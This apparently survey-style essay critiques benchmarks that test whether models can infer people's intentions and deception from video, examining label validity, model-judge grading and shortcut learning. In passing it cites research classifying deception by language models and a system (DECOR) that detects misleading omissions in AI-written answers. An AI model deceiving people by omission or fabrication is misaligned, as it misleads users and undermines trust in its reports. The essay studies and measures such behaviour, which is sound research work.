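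A question was kept only if three annotators agreed that a person performed the action, that the action was visible, and that it resembled the other actions grouped with it. Their agreement therefore doesn't confirm the answers about why the person acted.

About a quarter of the test questions don't mention an intention. One asks what a baby did after a boy pointed, and the answer is that the baby looked where he was pointing. Li and colleagues reason that the boy's intention links the two events, but a model could answer by noticing what happened next.

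Each question has five options, so guessing would give 20%. The table shows the main results.

| Judge | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question and options only | 2023 | 51.6% |
| Basic video model | 2023 | 51.4% |
| Li and colleagues' full system | 2023 | 57.6% |
| Updated system with GPT-4 | 2026 | 64.8% |
| People | 2023 | 78.5% |

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, did as well without the video as a model trained to use it. One question asks why a baby put a spoon in his mouth, and common sense is enough to pick the answer "eat food".

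The updated system in the 2026 version of *IntentQA* (Li, Wei and colleagues) gives GPT-4 a written description of the video and the video model's confidence in each option. Removing either one alone lowered GPT-4's score by about two points. Li and colleagues don't report a score with both removed, so common sense may also account for much of the 64.8%.

The human score is surprisingly low for such everyday scenes, perhaps partly because some options are ambiguous. For the question of how a man showed that he wanted a drink, "point his finger" is correct and "with his hands" is wrong. In the spoon question, "to feed himself" is wrong because his mother was feeding him.

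The 2026 version also tests whether models notice small changes to the right answer. It creates new wrong options by changing a verb, a noun or the person's gender. For verbs and nouns, InstructGPT suggested 20 replacements, and software sorted them by how similar they were to the original. Some of the new options are poor tests. For example, "guide the plane" counts as wrong when the right answer is "direct the plane", although the two mean nearly the same thing. The software classed "choreograph" as more similar to "direct" than "guide" is.

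Leaving out the answer options would solve this problem, and *IntentVLM* (2026) describes an open-ended form of the IntentQA questions. But someone then has to decide whether an answer such as "he's hungry" means the same as "eat food".

### How much of IntentBench needs the video

IntentBench, which appeared in 2025 with a model called HumanOmniV2, combines questions from three older collections. Of its 2,689 questions, 2,356 come from Social-IQ 2.0, 133 ask which emotions someone is showing, and 200 ask whether a speaker is lying. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (de Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues, 2026) checked how well these questions work.

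Four small language models first answered the Social-IQ questions without the videos. All four picked the right answer to 616 questions, or 26%. If the models had guessed independently, all four would have been right on about ten questions.

IntentBench's makers had tried to remove easy questions. In 1,264 of them, they replaced at least one wrong option with the right answer to another question about the same video, much as Guo, Li and Haffari had done. This made the questions harder for models that could watch the video, and HumanOmniV2's score on them fell from 88% to 76%. But it made them slightly easier for models without the video, presumably because some of the new options didn't fit the question. All four language models answered 42% of the altered questions correctly, compared with 39% of them before the change and 7% of the questions that were never altered.

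De Vries and colleagues also found 192 broken questions, about 7% of the benchmark. In some, a replacement option was identical to the right answer. Others were already broken in Social-IQ 2.0, where the answer marked correct was sometimes a note such as "N/A (Wrong video clip)".

Removing the broken questions and the 616 easy ones left 1,899. The table shows how Qwen2.5-Omni, a 2025 model with seven billion parameters, did on these. Its training questions came from the same sources as most of the test questions. Guessing would get about 28% right.

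| What the model received | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 46.9% | 62.0% |
| The same, with a written description of the video | 62.1% | 68.6% |
| The same, with the video and sound instead | 63.2% | 69.5% |

After training, the model scored 62% without any information about the scene, almost as high as its score with the video before training. A score in the low sixties on IntentBench is therefore weak evidence that a model understands what people want.

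Qwen2.5-Omni also did hardly better with the video than with a written description of it. Another model had written the descriptions without seeing the questions, so they could easily have left out an important glance or change of tone. Either such details rarely decide the answer to these questions, or Qwen2.5-Omni fails to detect them in the video. Testing people on the descriptions alone would help show which explanation is right.

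The best score on the 1,899 questions was 70.4%, from the same model after training on more varied data. HumanOmniV2, which is based on Qwen2.5-Omni and writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 66.9% and took almost seven times as long per question. These are all small models by the standards of December 2026, and larger ones might get more from the video.

The 200 questions about lying come from MDPE, one of the two datasets used to train ThinkDeception. Models scored between 58% and 64% on them, which de Vries and colleagues call close to chance. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60% without video or audio of the speaker, both before and after training. The question is essentially the same for every clip, so the model may have given the same answer every time. If so, a model can score 60% by repeating one answer, and HumanOmniV2's 64% is only eight more correct answers than that.

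### Goals set by a simulator

*MuMA-ToM* (2024) tests whether models can infer the goals and beliefs of two characters in a simulated home. In a simulation, the goal is set first and the software works out what the character does to achieve it, so the goal is known. Someone watching a home video can't be certain why a man pointed at a cup.

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, explains that MuMA-ToM splits the information between video and text, so a model has to combine them. In an invented example, the video shows Ben moving the milk from the fridge to a cupboard, and the text says that Anna later asked him where it was and he told her to look in the fridge. Ben seems to be helping her if the model has only the text, but with the video as well, he seems to be getting in her way.

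A question about Ben's goal might ask whether he is trying to help or hinder Anna, and a question about his belief might ask where he thinks the milk is. The model chooses from a list of answers, and its score is the share it gets right. The correct answers come from the simulated characters' goals and beliefs, so nobody has to interpret the scene to produce them.

The two kinds of question depend on each other. If someone else had moved the milk while Ben was out, the same reply would be an honest mistake, and he would be trying to help. A model that says Ben is hindering Anna but also that he thinks the milk is in the fridge contradicts itself, though one of its answers may be right. Counting a scene as correct only when both answers are right would avoid giving credit for such a guess.

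A simulation also makes it possible to calculate how strongly an action points to a goal:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

Suppose a character is equally likely to be helping or hindering, and he moves the milk out of reach 10% of the time when helping and 80% of the time when hindering. Seeing him move it raises the probability that he is hindering from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. In a real kitchen, nobody knows these percentages, and he may have moved the milk for another reason, such as cleaning the fridge.

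*MuMA-ToM* tested people and leading multimodal models of the time, and introduced a system that beat all the other models. That advantage may not carry over to real homes, because the simulated scenes have at most two characters and only three possible social goals. MMToM-QA, an earlier benchmark in the same simulated home, is even simpler, with one person looking for objects. According to the survey, the main limitation of current multimodal tests is their reliance on household settings and synthetic videos, and real-world video is needed.

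With real-world video, researchers would again have to ask annotators what the people in it wanted. They could instead give volunteers a secret goal and let them control the simulated characters. The volunteers would behave less predictably than a program, and the labels would be about as reliable as those for lies told on instruction.

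## Strategy games with written explanations of hidden intent

In *MISID*, a benchmark from April 2026, models write their own explanations of a player's hidden intent, so they can't guess the answer from badly written options. The benchmark has 3,962 utterances from 9.15 hours of online videos of strategy games. The players have secret roles, belong to rival camps and vote each other out. Only 15 people appear, in what seem to be about ten games averaging 12 players each. The longest game has 555 turns, so a model may have to connect a remark with something a player said half an hour earlier.

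### What fixes the reference answer

The annotations have two layers. The first records the speaker's identity, her emotion and its strength, and whether the utterance is subjective. The second covers the wider conversation, including relevant earlier events, how confident the speaker seems, and whether her words clash with her face or voice. Language models drafted the annotations, and four people then checked them, reviewed each other's work, and looked for contradictions between text, sound and video.

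As in the Werewolf recordings, the game assigns each player a role but doesn't determine why she makes a particular remark. The researchers don't report asking any of the players for their reasons, so the reference answer is one interpretation of the scene, which a language model wrote and four people accepted.

People who check a model's draft tend to agree with it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers labelled themes in conversations about Covid vaccines and community support. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 47% against the majority labels of people working unaided, and 79% against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also made the annotators agree more with each other, so close agreement among checkers would not be much reassurance that their labels are right.

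Such drafts may also favour other models. In the same experiment, Llama 3.1's labels scored 44% against the unaided human labels but 62% against GPT-4's labels. The four people who checked *MISID* may have been more careful than crowdworkers, but the researchers don't report how often the checkers changed a draft or how well they agreed with each other.

The lie labels in *MISID* are also puzzling. The dataset labels 1,771 utterances (44.7%) as lies and the rest as truths, with no third option, although it classes 82% of all utterances as subjective. In the Ego4D part of MIDA, where questions and opinions count as neutral, only about 3% of utterances are lies. Differences between the games may explain some of this gap, but the lie label in *MISID* probably also covers insincere opinions and misleading truths.

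The researchers also assume that a mismatch between a speaker's words and expression can reveal what the speaker really thinks. If the annotators used such mismatches to decide who was lying, a model could earn points by relying on the same cues, even though there is little evidence that they indicate lying.

### Scoring one answer by hand

A model first names the player's role and decides whether she lied. The role score is

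Role accuracy = (1/N) Σ rᵢ

where N is the number of cases and rᵢ is 1 for the exact role, a partial score for the right camp only, and 0 otherwise.

The model also explains its judgment of the role, its judgment of the lie, and the hidden intent. A model judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's answer, gives each explanation one mark for its use of the key facts (F) and one for how well its logic matches the reference (L). The score for each explanation is

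S = αF + βL

where α and β are weights. The intent score has one more rule. If the camp or the lie verdict is wrong, the score can't exceed a cap τ:

Intent score = min(τ, S)

The paper gives no values for α, β or τ and doesn't name the judge. The example below assumes equal weights, marks out of 100, a cap of 30 and half a point for the right camp.

In this invented game, Mei and Tom are both werewolves. Just before a vote, Mei says, "I trust Tom more than anyone here." According to the reference answer, she is a werewolf, she is lying, and she wants to save her partner. The key facts are that she defended Tom earlier, they have voted together twice, and several players now suspect him. A model answers that Mei is the Minion, another role on the werewolves' side, and that she is lying to protect Tom because he is a werewolf. It mentions the first two key facts.

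| Part of the answer | Assessment | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Right camp, wrong role | 0.5 of 1 |
| Lie verdict | Matches the reference | 1 of 1 |
| Facts | Two of three | F = 67 |
| Logic | Right aim, but nothing about the danger from the vote | L = 80 |
| Intent score | 0.5 × 67 + 0.5 × 80, with no cap | 73.5 |

If a second model wrote the same explanation but said that Mei isn't lying, because she trusts her partner, its intent score would drop to 30. The second answer is arguably better, though, since a true statement isn't a lie even if it misleads.

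The cap is meant to stop a plausible story with the wrong facts from scoring well, which is reasonable, but it also makes the intent score partly a measure of lie detection. A model with flawless explanations but 45% lie accuracy could score at most 61.5%, because the cap would apply to 55% of its answers. Across the 19 published results, lie accuracy and intent score correlate at 0.74. Some of that correlation may exist because better models are better at both tasks. Also reporting the intent score without the cap would help separate this from the cap's effect.

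### Can a model judge grade an explanation of motive?

The closest test of such grading is in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026). Models explained what a murderer did and why, and three model judges graded the explanations against reference answers. On a sample of 100, the judges' average score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human scores. This is probably good enough to tell strong models from weak ones over many answers, but any single grade could be quite wrong.

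Human graders don't fully agree either. In *CineMME* (2026), which has open questions about films, two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.75, and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' average. The second correlation is higher partly because an average of two scores is less noisy than a single score. The judge's correlation with a single expert would be about 0.71, slightly below the correlation between the experts.

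*PsycheMME* (2026) reports a more favorable result, with five psychology experts endorsing 90% of a judge's decisions about social videos. However, the experts saw the judge's labels and justifications before giving their own opinions, so they may have been swayed in the same way as Schroeder and colleagues' annotators.

The reference answer seems to matter more than the choice of judge. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had several models grade exam answers. Removing the detailed marking criteria made no measurable difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. When Lin removed that too, agreement between judges fell from 0.89 to 0.63, where 1 means the choice of judge makes no difference. This supports giving the judge a reference, but if the reference misreads a player's motive, even a very consistent judge will reward the misreading.

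References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges given only a reference assign low scores to correct answers missing from it. Mei might want both to save Tom and to find out who will follow her lead. If the reference lists only the first aim, a model that mentions only the second could lose marks.

Some judges grade by their own answer when it conflicts with the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and checked whether judges still graded by the reference. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5 never lost more than three points, so this may be less of a problem with newer judges. It may also be less of a problem when the reference explains a player's motive, because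 a judge is likely to have a less firm answer of its own than it does on science questions.

A more worrying result for hidden intent comes from *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and trained raters' grades for one-sentence interpretations of what people meant in interviews. One speaker had said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot". The raters gave 4.89 out of 5 to the interpretation that she was astonished, while Claude gave it 2 because she hadn't explicitly said so. Claude gave full marks to another interpretation, which stayed on topic but got only 2.22 from the raters. Claude apparently had no reference interpretation, and having one might have helped. But the whole task in *MISID* is to infer what a speaker hasn't said.

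Researchers often check judges by comparing them with each other, which is cheaper than hiring experts. The usual measure is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In *LF-VideoQA* (2026), three judges decided whether answers about films asserted, contradicted or omitted each of the claims in a marking scheme. Every pair of judges had a κ between 0.71 and 0.78. Splitting an explanation into small claims probably makes it easier to grade consistently, and the same could be done with the key facts in *MISID*.

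Consistent judges can still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found two that gave nearly the same verdicts every time but clearly favoured an answer because of its position. The ranking of judges also changed a lot from test to test, with Llama 3.3 coming fifth on one and 20th on another. A judge that grades exams well may therefore not grade explanations of motive well.

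Grading errors also distort the final scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the simple case in which each answer is right or wrong. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of the right answers and rejects a share q₀ of the wrong ones, a model whose true score is θ will appear to score

q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model that is right 30% of the time scores 48%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. A lenient judge could narrow the gaps between models' intent scores in the same way, although those scores aren't simply right or wrong.

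The errors may not affect all models equally. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges relying on their own answers inflated the scores of weaker models, especially ones from the same company, because the judges and those models shared some mistakes. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. Nobody can check *MISID* for either problem without knowing which models drafted the references and graded the answers.

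### Nineteen results, perhaps from 26 cases

The researchers tested 16 models zero-shot, three of them twice, once with video and once with text. The table shows a selection, in percent.

| Model | Input | Role accuracy | Lie accuracy | Intent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Video | 53.85 | 53.88 | 49.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Text | 51.92 | 50.33 | 44.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Text | 50.48 | 57.69 | 43.35 |
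| GPT-5.1 | Text | 44.23 | 53.85 | 36.46 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | Text | 42.31 | 23.08 | 21.69 |
| Average of nine models | Video | 34.35 | 45.34 | 29.73 |
| Average of ten models | Text | 45.05 | 44.25 | 34.22 |

Gemini 3 Flash, a 2025 Google model, has the best intent score, at 49.52%. This doesn't mean it understood half of the hidden intentions, because the cap applied to at least the roughly 46% of cases where it was wrong about lies. If the cap were 30, its other explanations must have averaged at least 66 out of 100.

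It's also unclear what a model would score with no insight into the players' intent. A stock answer such as "She wants to avoid suspicion and survive the vote" would fit many moments in these games, and the researchers don't report how it would score. They don't report a human score either.

Average lie accuracy was about 45% for both groups. Always answering "truth" would score 55.3% if the scored cases had the same mix of lies and truths as the full dataset, and only two of the 19 results are higher. The researchers don't report separate figures for lies and truths, so the low scores could come from a bad threshold, an inability to tell the two apart, or both.

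The scores also suggest that the test was tiny. Thirteen of the 19 lie accuracies match multiples of 1/26, such as 23.08% (6 of 26) and 61.54% (16 of 26). A score with two decimals would match one by chance about once in 385 times. Of the 19 intent scores, 18 correspond to a whole number of points out of 26, and the other includes a half point. Seventeen of the role scores also fit whole or half points out of 26, which is why the example above gives half a point for the right camp.

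The researchers don't state the number of scored cases, so 26 is an inference. The six other lie accuracies don't fit 26 cases, perhaps because they are averages of several runs. The emotion and subjectivity scores don't fit either, so those tasks probably used more items.

With 26 independent cases, the 95% margin around a score of 50% is about 19 points either way. Even the best lie accuracy, 61.54%, has an interval from 43% to 78%. The margin for intent scores depends on how much the marks vary. If the marks had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin would be about 10 points, more than the gap between the top three models.

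The true uncertainty is probably greater. Twenty-six is about the number of players in two games, and cases from the same game would share events and speakers. Averaging over models doesn't solve this if they all judged the same few cases. It is also not certain that 55.3% of such a small set were truths.

The researchers also tried a scaffolding system called FRACTAM, which turns the video and sound into separate written descriptions, retrieves relevant earlier events, and has the model write out a chain of evidence before it answers. The average intent score of the ten text models rose from 34.2% to 42.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 53.3%. Nine of the ten models improved, so the gain may well be real. But role and lie accuracy also rose, so some of the gain may come from fewer capped answers rather than better explanations.

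### Does video make the answers worse?

The researchers conclude that raw video harms strategic reasoning, saying that text models consistently outperform video models on every strategic measure. But in their own results, the video group averages about one point higher on lie accuracy, and a model that received video has the highest intent score.

The video and text groups contain different models, so their averages are hard to compare. Five of the nine video models are Qwen models, compared with two of the ten text models, and Qwen models had low intent scores with either kind of input. Without them, the average intent score is 37.2% for video and 37.0% for text.

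The three models that appear in both groups allow a fairer comparison.

| Model | Role: video | Role: text | Lie: video | Lie: text | Intent: video | Intent: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.15 | 51.92 | 50.16 | 49.84 | 39.77 | 41.23 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 53.37 | 57.69 | 53.82 | 61.54 | 32.69 | 40.85 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 13.46 | 17.31 | 30.77 | 34.62 | 22.12 | 23.27 |

Models did better with text in eight of these nine comparisons, and in all six for the explanations of roles and lies. The direction of these differences supports the researchers, but most of them are small. If there were 26 cases, Qwen3.5-Plus's gains in role and lie accuracy would amount to one point each. Only Grok-4-Fast did much better with text, gaining eight percentage points on intent.

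The text models received written descriptions of the players' behaviour as well as their words, so the comparison is between watching the players and reading about them. De Vries and colleagues also found little difference between video and a written description on IntentBench, and adding video frames had mixed effects in Kang and colleagues' Werewolf tests. If the descriptions came from annotations that people had already checked, the text models had a cleaner account of the scene than the video models could extract from the footage.

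The researchers blame the video models' low scores partly on invented visual details. That may be true, but the figure they cite is the group's average intent score, which would also be low if the models identified every visual detail correctly but misjudged the motive. Counting invented details in the models' descriptions would be better evidence. To find out what video adds, researchers could test the same model on several hundred cases using the transcript alone, the transcript with written descriptions, and the transcript with the video.

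## Withholding, evasion and other ways of managing information

Most lie-detection benchmarks sort statements into truths and lies, so they have no suitable label for a speaker who dodges a question or who answers truthfully but omits the part that matters. InfoCon, a benchmark that Bian and colleagues released in November 2026, has separate labels for both. It contains 29,480 clips of at most 12 seconds, with 18,237 from 15 films and 11,243 from 151 of the Werewolf games that Lai and colleagues collected. A model receives the video and audio of a clip and chooses one of six descriptions of how the speaker handles information.

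Suppose Sam missed a shift for a job interview at a rival company, and his manager asks where he was. The table shows a hypothetical answer for each class.

| Class | Sam's answer | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | "I had a job interview at another company." | Consistent |
| Selective withholding | "I had an appointment in town." | Consistent |
| Inadvertent leakage | "The interview ran late. I mean, the appointment." | Consistent |
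| Active fabrication | "I was in bed with a fever." | Inconsistent |
| Evasive response | "Can we talk about today's orders first?" | Inconsistent |
| Defensive counterclaim | "Whoever says they saw me there is making it up!" | Inconsistent |

Withholding gives the listener part of what she asked for, while evasion gives her none of it. A counterclaim responds to a challenge, for example when the manager says that a colleague saw Sam in a rival's lobby. It may be just as false as a fabrication and differs only in that it responds to a challenge. The last column gives a simpler label, determined by the class, for whether the behaviour is "consistent" with truthful communication.

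### Information manipulation theory

The classes draw on information manipulation theory, which the communication researcher Steven McCornack published in 1992. McCornack had asked people what they would say in situations where the truth was awkward, without telling them whether to lie. Most answers mixed true and false elements, so they couldn't be classed simply as lies or as honest answers.

McCornack described such answers using the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in a conversation expect each other to say enough (quantity), say what is true (quality), stay relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). A speaker can mislead by breaking one of these expectations without the listener noticing. Sam's "appointment in town" misleads his manager because the manager assumes Sam would have mentioned anything important.

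Most of InfoCon's classes correspond to violations of these four expectations. Withholding violates quantity, fabrication and false counterclaims violate quality, and evasion violates relation or manner. Leakage has no counterpart in the theory because it is a failed attempt to hide something. InfoCon gives each clip only one label, although McCornack's main observation was that people mix these methods within a single answer.

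Markowitz and Levine point out that the theory explains how people produce deceptive messages, not how to detect them. It predicts that omission is the most common form of deception, and the economics experiment in *Deceptive Communication* offers some support. People with private information and a reason to mislead preferred to avoid a direct lie, especially when they could tell part of the truth instead. McCornack and colleagues published a more detailed version of the theory in 2014, but *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026) describes itself as the first formal test of that version.

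### Counting withholding as consistent

Bian and colleagues put withholding in the same group as full disclosure because a withholding answer is consistent with the facts. The grouping seems odd if omission is the most common way to deceive. They add that "consistent" doesn't mean complete or free of misleading implications, and that someone can evade a question without saying anything false.

Other classifications group these behaviors differently. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies deception by language models, treats omission as one of three basic mechanisms of deception, alongside fabrication and the misleading use of true statements. *AVCORP* (2026) nearly reverses InfoCon's grouping. It lists a true account with strategic omissions as adversarial, and vague talk that commits to nothing as defensive, which can be good or bad.

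McCornack's theory suggests a better test, whether speakers hide that they are holding something back. If Sam says "I'd rather not discuss it", his manager knows he is keeping something back and forms no false belief, but InfoCon would probably still call this evasion and therefore inconsistent. If he says "I had an appointment", the manager may believe she has the whole story, yet InfoCon counts this answer as consistent. Withholding can also be innocent, as when Sam leaves out a medical detail that is none of his manager's business.

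InfoCon doesn't count its 5,362 withholding clips as inconsistent, so a high score on this label doesn't mean that a model can detect deception by omission. Counting them as inconsistent would raise the share of inconsistent clips from 40.3% to 58.5%.

### How a clip gets its label

One of the clips comes from *Becky Sharp*, a 1935 film about a social climber who marries an army officer, Rawdon Crawley. In the 10.72-second clip, Becky tells her husband that she has "something to sell" and expects him to want it.

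To label a clip like this, Bian and colleagues give several AI agents the complete film, its subtitles, and an independent text such as a screenplay, play or novel. For the games, the agents get the players' roles instead. Four agents each work out one part of the situation:

| What the agents establish | Becky's clip |
|---|---|
| The facts | There is a sensitive item behind the proposed sale |
| What the speaker knows | Becky knows what it is and why it matters |
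| What the listener could expect | Rawdon could expect a direct explanation |
| How the response relates to these | Becky truthfully announces a sale but leaves out the item and its strategic importance |

Another agent then chooses the class, in this case selective withholding. A final check covers the timing, the evidence, the clip's quality, and whether the label fits its definition.

This method has a clear advantage over judging Becky's manner, because the labels are based on what the story establishes that she knows. But a fact from Thackeray's *Vanity Fair* may be wrong for the film. According to TCM's *Becky Sharp*, the screenwriter worked from an 1899 play based on the novel, and the film follows the novel only loosely.

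The label also depends on where the clip ends. People who announce that they have something to sell usually say what it is a moment later. If Becky did that, she was only pausing for effect, and it would be wrong to label her opening line "withholding".

### What a 12-second clip leaves out

The tested model receives only the clip. It isn't told what Becky is selling, what Rawdon has asked or what happens next, so it can't compare her answer with the facts. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that different situations can produce similar clips, and that a well-supported label may be impossible to recover from the clip alone.

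This puts a ceiling on accuracy. For a clip x and possible labels y, the best any judge can achieve is

Highest possible accuracy = average over clips of max P(y | x)

where P(y | x) is the probability of label y given everything in the clip. Suppose ten speakers say "I had an appointment in town" in much the same way. If six are hiding something and four have nothing to add, the best strategy is to answer "withholding" every time, which is right six times out of ten. Nobody knows how high the ceiling is for InfoCon.

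The published human figures don't measure how well people can label the clips without other evidence. Two graduate students independently labelled 100 clips using the full evidence. They chose the same class for 83% of them (95% interval 74% to 89%), with a chance-corrected agreement (κ) of 0.78. Human labels agreed with InfoCon's 86% of the time, with a κ of 0.82.

These figures show that people with the same evidence usually choose the same label, but not how well anyone could do with 12 seconds of video. They are also less reassuring if the evidence included the agents' summaries of the facts, because the students would then have started from the agents' interpretation of the scene.

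Withholding is much easier to detect when the facts are available. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, apply McCornack's theory to answers written by AI models, and their system receives the background facts as well as the answer. It splits the background into single facts and gives each fact i a weight wᵢ from 1 for a minor detail to 3 for a decisive one. It then scores how badly the answer handles each fact on quantity, quality, relation and manner, from 0 to 1. With mᵢ as the average of the four scores, the deception index is

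M = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

For Sam's "appointment in town", the decisive fact is the job interview. The system might score it 1 for quantity because he leaves it out, 0.66 for manner because "appointment" is vague, and 0 for the other two, which averages 0.415. If the only other fact is that he was in town, with a weight of 1 and a score of 0, the index is 3 × 0.415 / 4, or 0.31.

The system's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 93.5% with GPT-4o and 97.4% with Claude Opus 4.6 on 600 answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in scenarios designed to encourage deception. GPT-4o reached 89.9% when simply asked for a verdict, so the four dimensions don't explain most of this performance. The system's AUC with GPT-4o was only 65.4% on 47 longer conversations, where it had to take its facts from the conversation itself. The two tests differ in other ways, but one would expect such a drop if separate background facts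 matter.

### Scores on InfoCon

The table shows results, as percentages, on InfoCon's test set of 4,022 clips. The constant-answer scores are calculated from the number of test clips in each class.

| Model | Training on InfoCon | Six classes: macro-F1 | Six classes: accuracy | Consistent or not: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "full disclosure" | – | 7.8 | 30.4 | 56.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B, video only | No | 5.8 | 21.1 | 56.1 |
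| Qwen3-Omni | No | 23.6 | 25.8 | 59.4 |
| AffectGPT | No | 23.9 | 31.4 | 51.9 |
| CA2ST | Yes | 18.0 | 42.1 | 70.4 |
| CAV-MAE | Yes | 23.5 | 38.6 | 66.9 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | Yes | 27.4 | 45.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Yes | 39.3 | 52.7 | 73.0 |

AffectGPT, a model specialised in emotion, had the best zero-shot macro-F1, at 23.9%, but its accuracy was only one point higher than always answering "full disclosure" would give. InternVL3.5's scores almost exactly match those of a model that labels every clip "withholding". Bian and colleagues did not test the strongest closed models of 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what such models could do.

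The zero-shot result published for a newer version of Emotion-LLaMA can't be right as it stands. The reported accuracy on the consistency label is 68.1%, and the average recall across consistent and inconsistent clips is 50.1%. Because 56.1% of the test clips are consistent, a model with that average recall could reach an accuracy of at most about 56%.

Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-Omni's macro-F1 from 23.6% to 39.3%, but not for every class:

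| Class | Share of film clips | Share of game clips | Test clips | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 59.0% | 9.7% | 1,224 | 19.1% | 63.1% |
| Withholding | 17.1% | 20.0% | 846 | 32.0% | 25.7% |
| Leakage | 1.4% | 1.2% | 187 | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Fabrication | 11.4% | 7.8% | 388 | 15.7% | 29.1% |
| Evasion | 3.6% | 41.6% | 972 | 33.4% | 65.7% |
| Counterclaim | 7.5% | 19.7% | 405 | 32.0% | 52.3% |

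The fall to zero for leakage doesn't mean much. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-Omni answered "leakage" for about 700 clips and was correct on 41 of them, hardly better than picking clips at random. After fine-tuning, it apparently never gave that answer, since its other five answers account for all the clips. Leakage makes up only 199 of the 25,458 training clips, so a model that never predicts it is penalized little in training.

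The fine-tuned model recognised only 16% of the withholding clips. Bian and colleagues note that rarity can't explain this result, because withholding is more common than several classes that improved. The model's published scores imply that it labelled at least 300 of the 846 withholding clips "full disclosure", more than twice as many as it labelled correctly. McCornack's theory would predict this confusion, since an answer that leaves something out can sound exactly like a complete one.

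### Film or game?

Bian and colleagues think the higher scores on the consistency label show that models can often tell broadly consistent behaviour from inconsistent behaviour. But a model could also score well by recognising whether a clip comes from a film or a game, which should be easy from the picture alone.

In the full dataset, 77.4% of film clips are consistent and 69.1% of game clips are inconsistent. Labeling every film clip consistent and every game clip inconsistent would be right for 21,892 of the 29,480 clips, or 74.3%. Fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni scored 73.0% on the test set. All clips from one film or game are in the same part of the dataset, so a model can't rely on familiar scenes, but it can still learn what films and games look like in general.

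The model's answers fit this explanation in two ways. Its precision and recall imply that it labeled about 2,517 test clips consistent and 1,505 inconsistent, close to the test set's 2,523 film clips and 1,499 game clips. Fine-tuning also helped most with the classes whose shares differ most between films and games. Full disclosure has the largest difference and the largest gain, followed by evasion, counterclaim and fabrication. Withholding and leakage are about equally common in both sources, and the model got worse at both after fine-tuning.

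The matching totals could be a coincidence, and withholding and leakage may be hard to recognise because they depend on facts outside the clip, so neither pattern is proof.

Qwen3-Omni must have used more than a clip's source to identify evasion. When it labeled a clip as evasion, it was right 86.7% of the time. The test set has 972 evasion clips, so even if all of them came from games, a model that gave that label to game clips at random would be right at most 65% of the time. Qwen3-Omni may have used the wording of evasive answers, or some other shortcut within the games.

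The paper gives the label shares for films and games only for the full dataset. The shares in the test part would help settle how much the source contributes. They must differ somewhat from the overall shares, since 56.1% of test clips are consistent, compared with 59.7% of all clips. The film-or-game rule would score 78.3% on the test part if the films there have the same share of consistent clips as in the full dataset, or 70.4% if the games do. The model's score of 73.0% is between the two.

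The shares could easily vary this much, because the test set has only about as many film clips as two films provide on average. Separate scores for films and games would be even more useful, since a model can't distinguish between clips from the same source by recognising the source.

### From films and games to the courtroom

Recognising films and games also doesn't help a model classify the courtroom clips, so they are a useful test of what Qwen3-Omni learned from InfoCon. Without training on those clips, the InfoCon-trained model classified 75 of 121 correctly (61.98%), while the original model classified 64 correctly. Bian and colleagues take the gain as a sign that models can learn general cues to how people manage information from InfoCon.

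The evidence for this is thin, though it may be true. With 75 correct answers, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from 53% to 70%, and it would be wider if it accounted for speakers who appear in more than one clip. The model's accuracy and macro-F1 are consistent with 53 correct answers on one class and 22 on the other, which means it still gave about three-quarters of the clips the same verdict.

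The model may also have learned to associate denials with the inconsistent group, because InfoCon's counterclaim class consists of people who forcefully deny an accusation. Denials are typical of the courtroom clips labelled deceptive, so the model could score higher on these clips without getting better at distinguishing honest denials from false ones. Comparing its classifications of true and false denials would show whether that ability had improved.

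## What the labels can and cannot show about hidden states

Researchers can't observe a speaker's mind directly, so they have to rely on outside evidence or the speaker's own report to tell true denials from false ones. The table compares how eight benchmarks do this.

| Benchmark | Source of the label | What it directly establishes | Likely errors | Constant-answer accuracy | Were people tested on the same input? |
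|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom clips | Verdicts and police findings | What a court or the police concluded | Wrong verdicts, true statements by guilty people, honest mistakes | 50% | Yes (56%) |
| MU3D | Instruction to lie | The speaker was told to contradict the feeling she reported | Mixed feelings, ignored instructions | 50% | On video (52%), not on transcripts |
| Box of Lies | Object in the box | Whether a description was accurate | Questions and true remarks labelled deceptive | 82% | No, players judged whole rounds |
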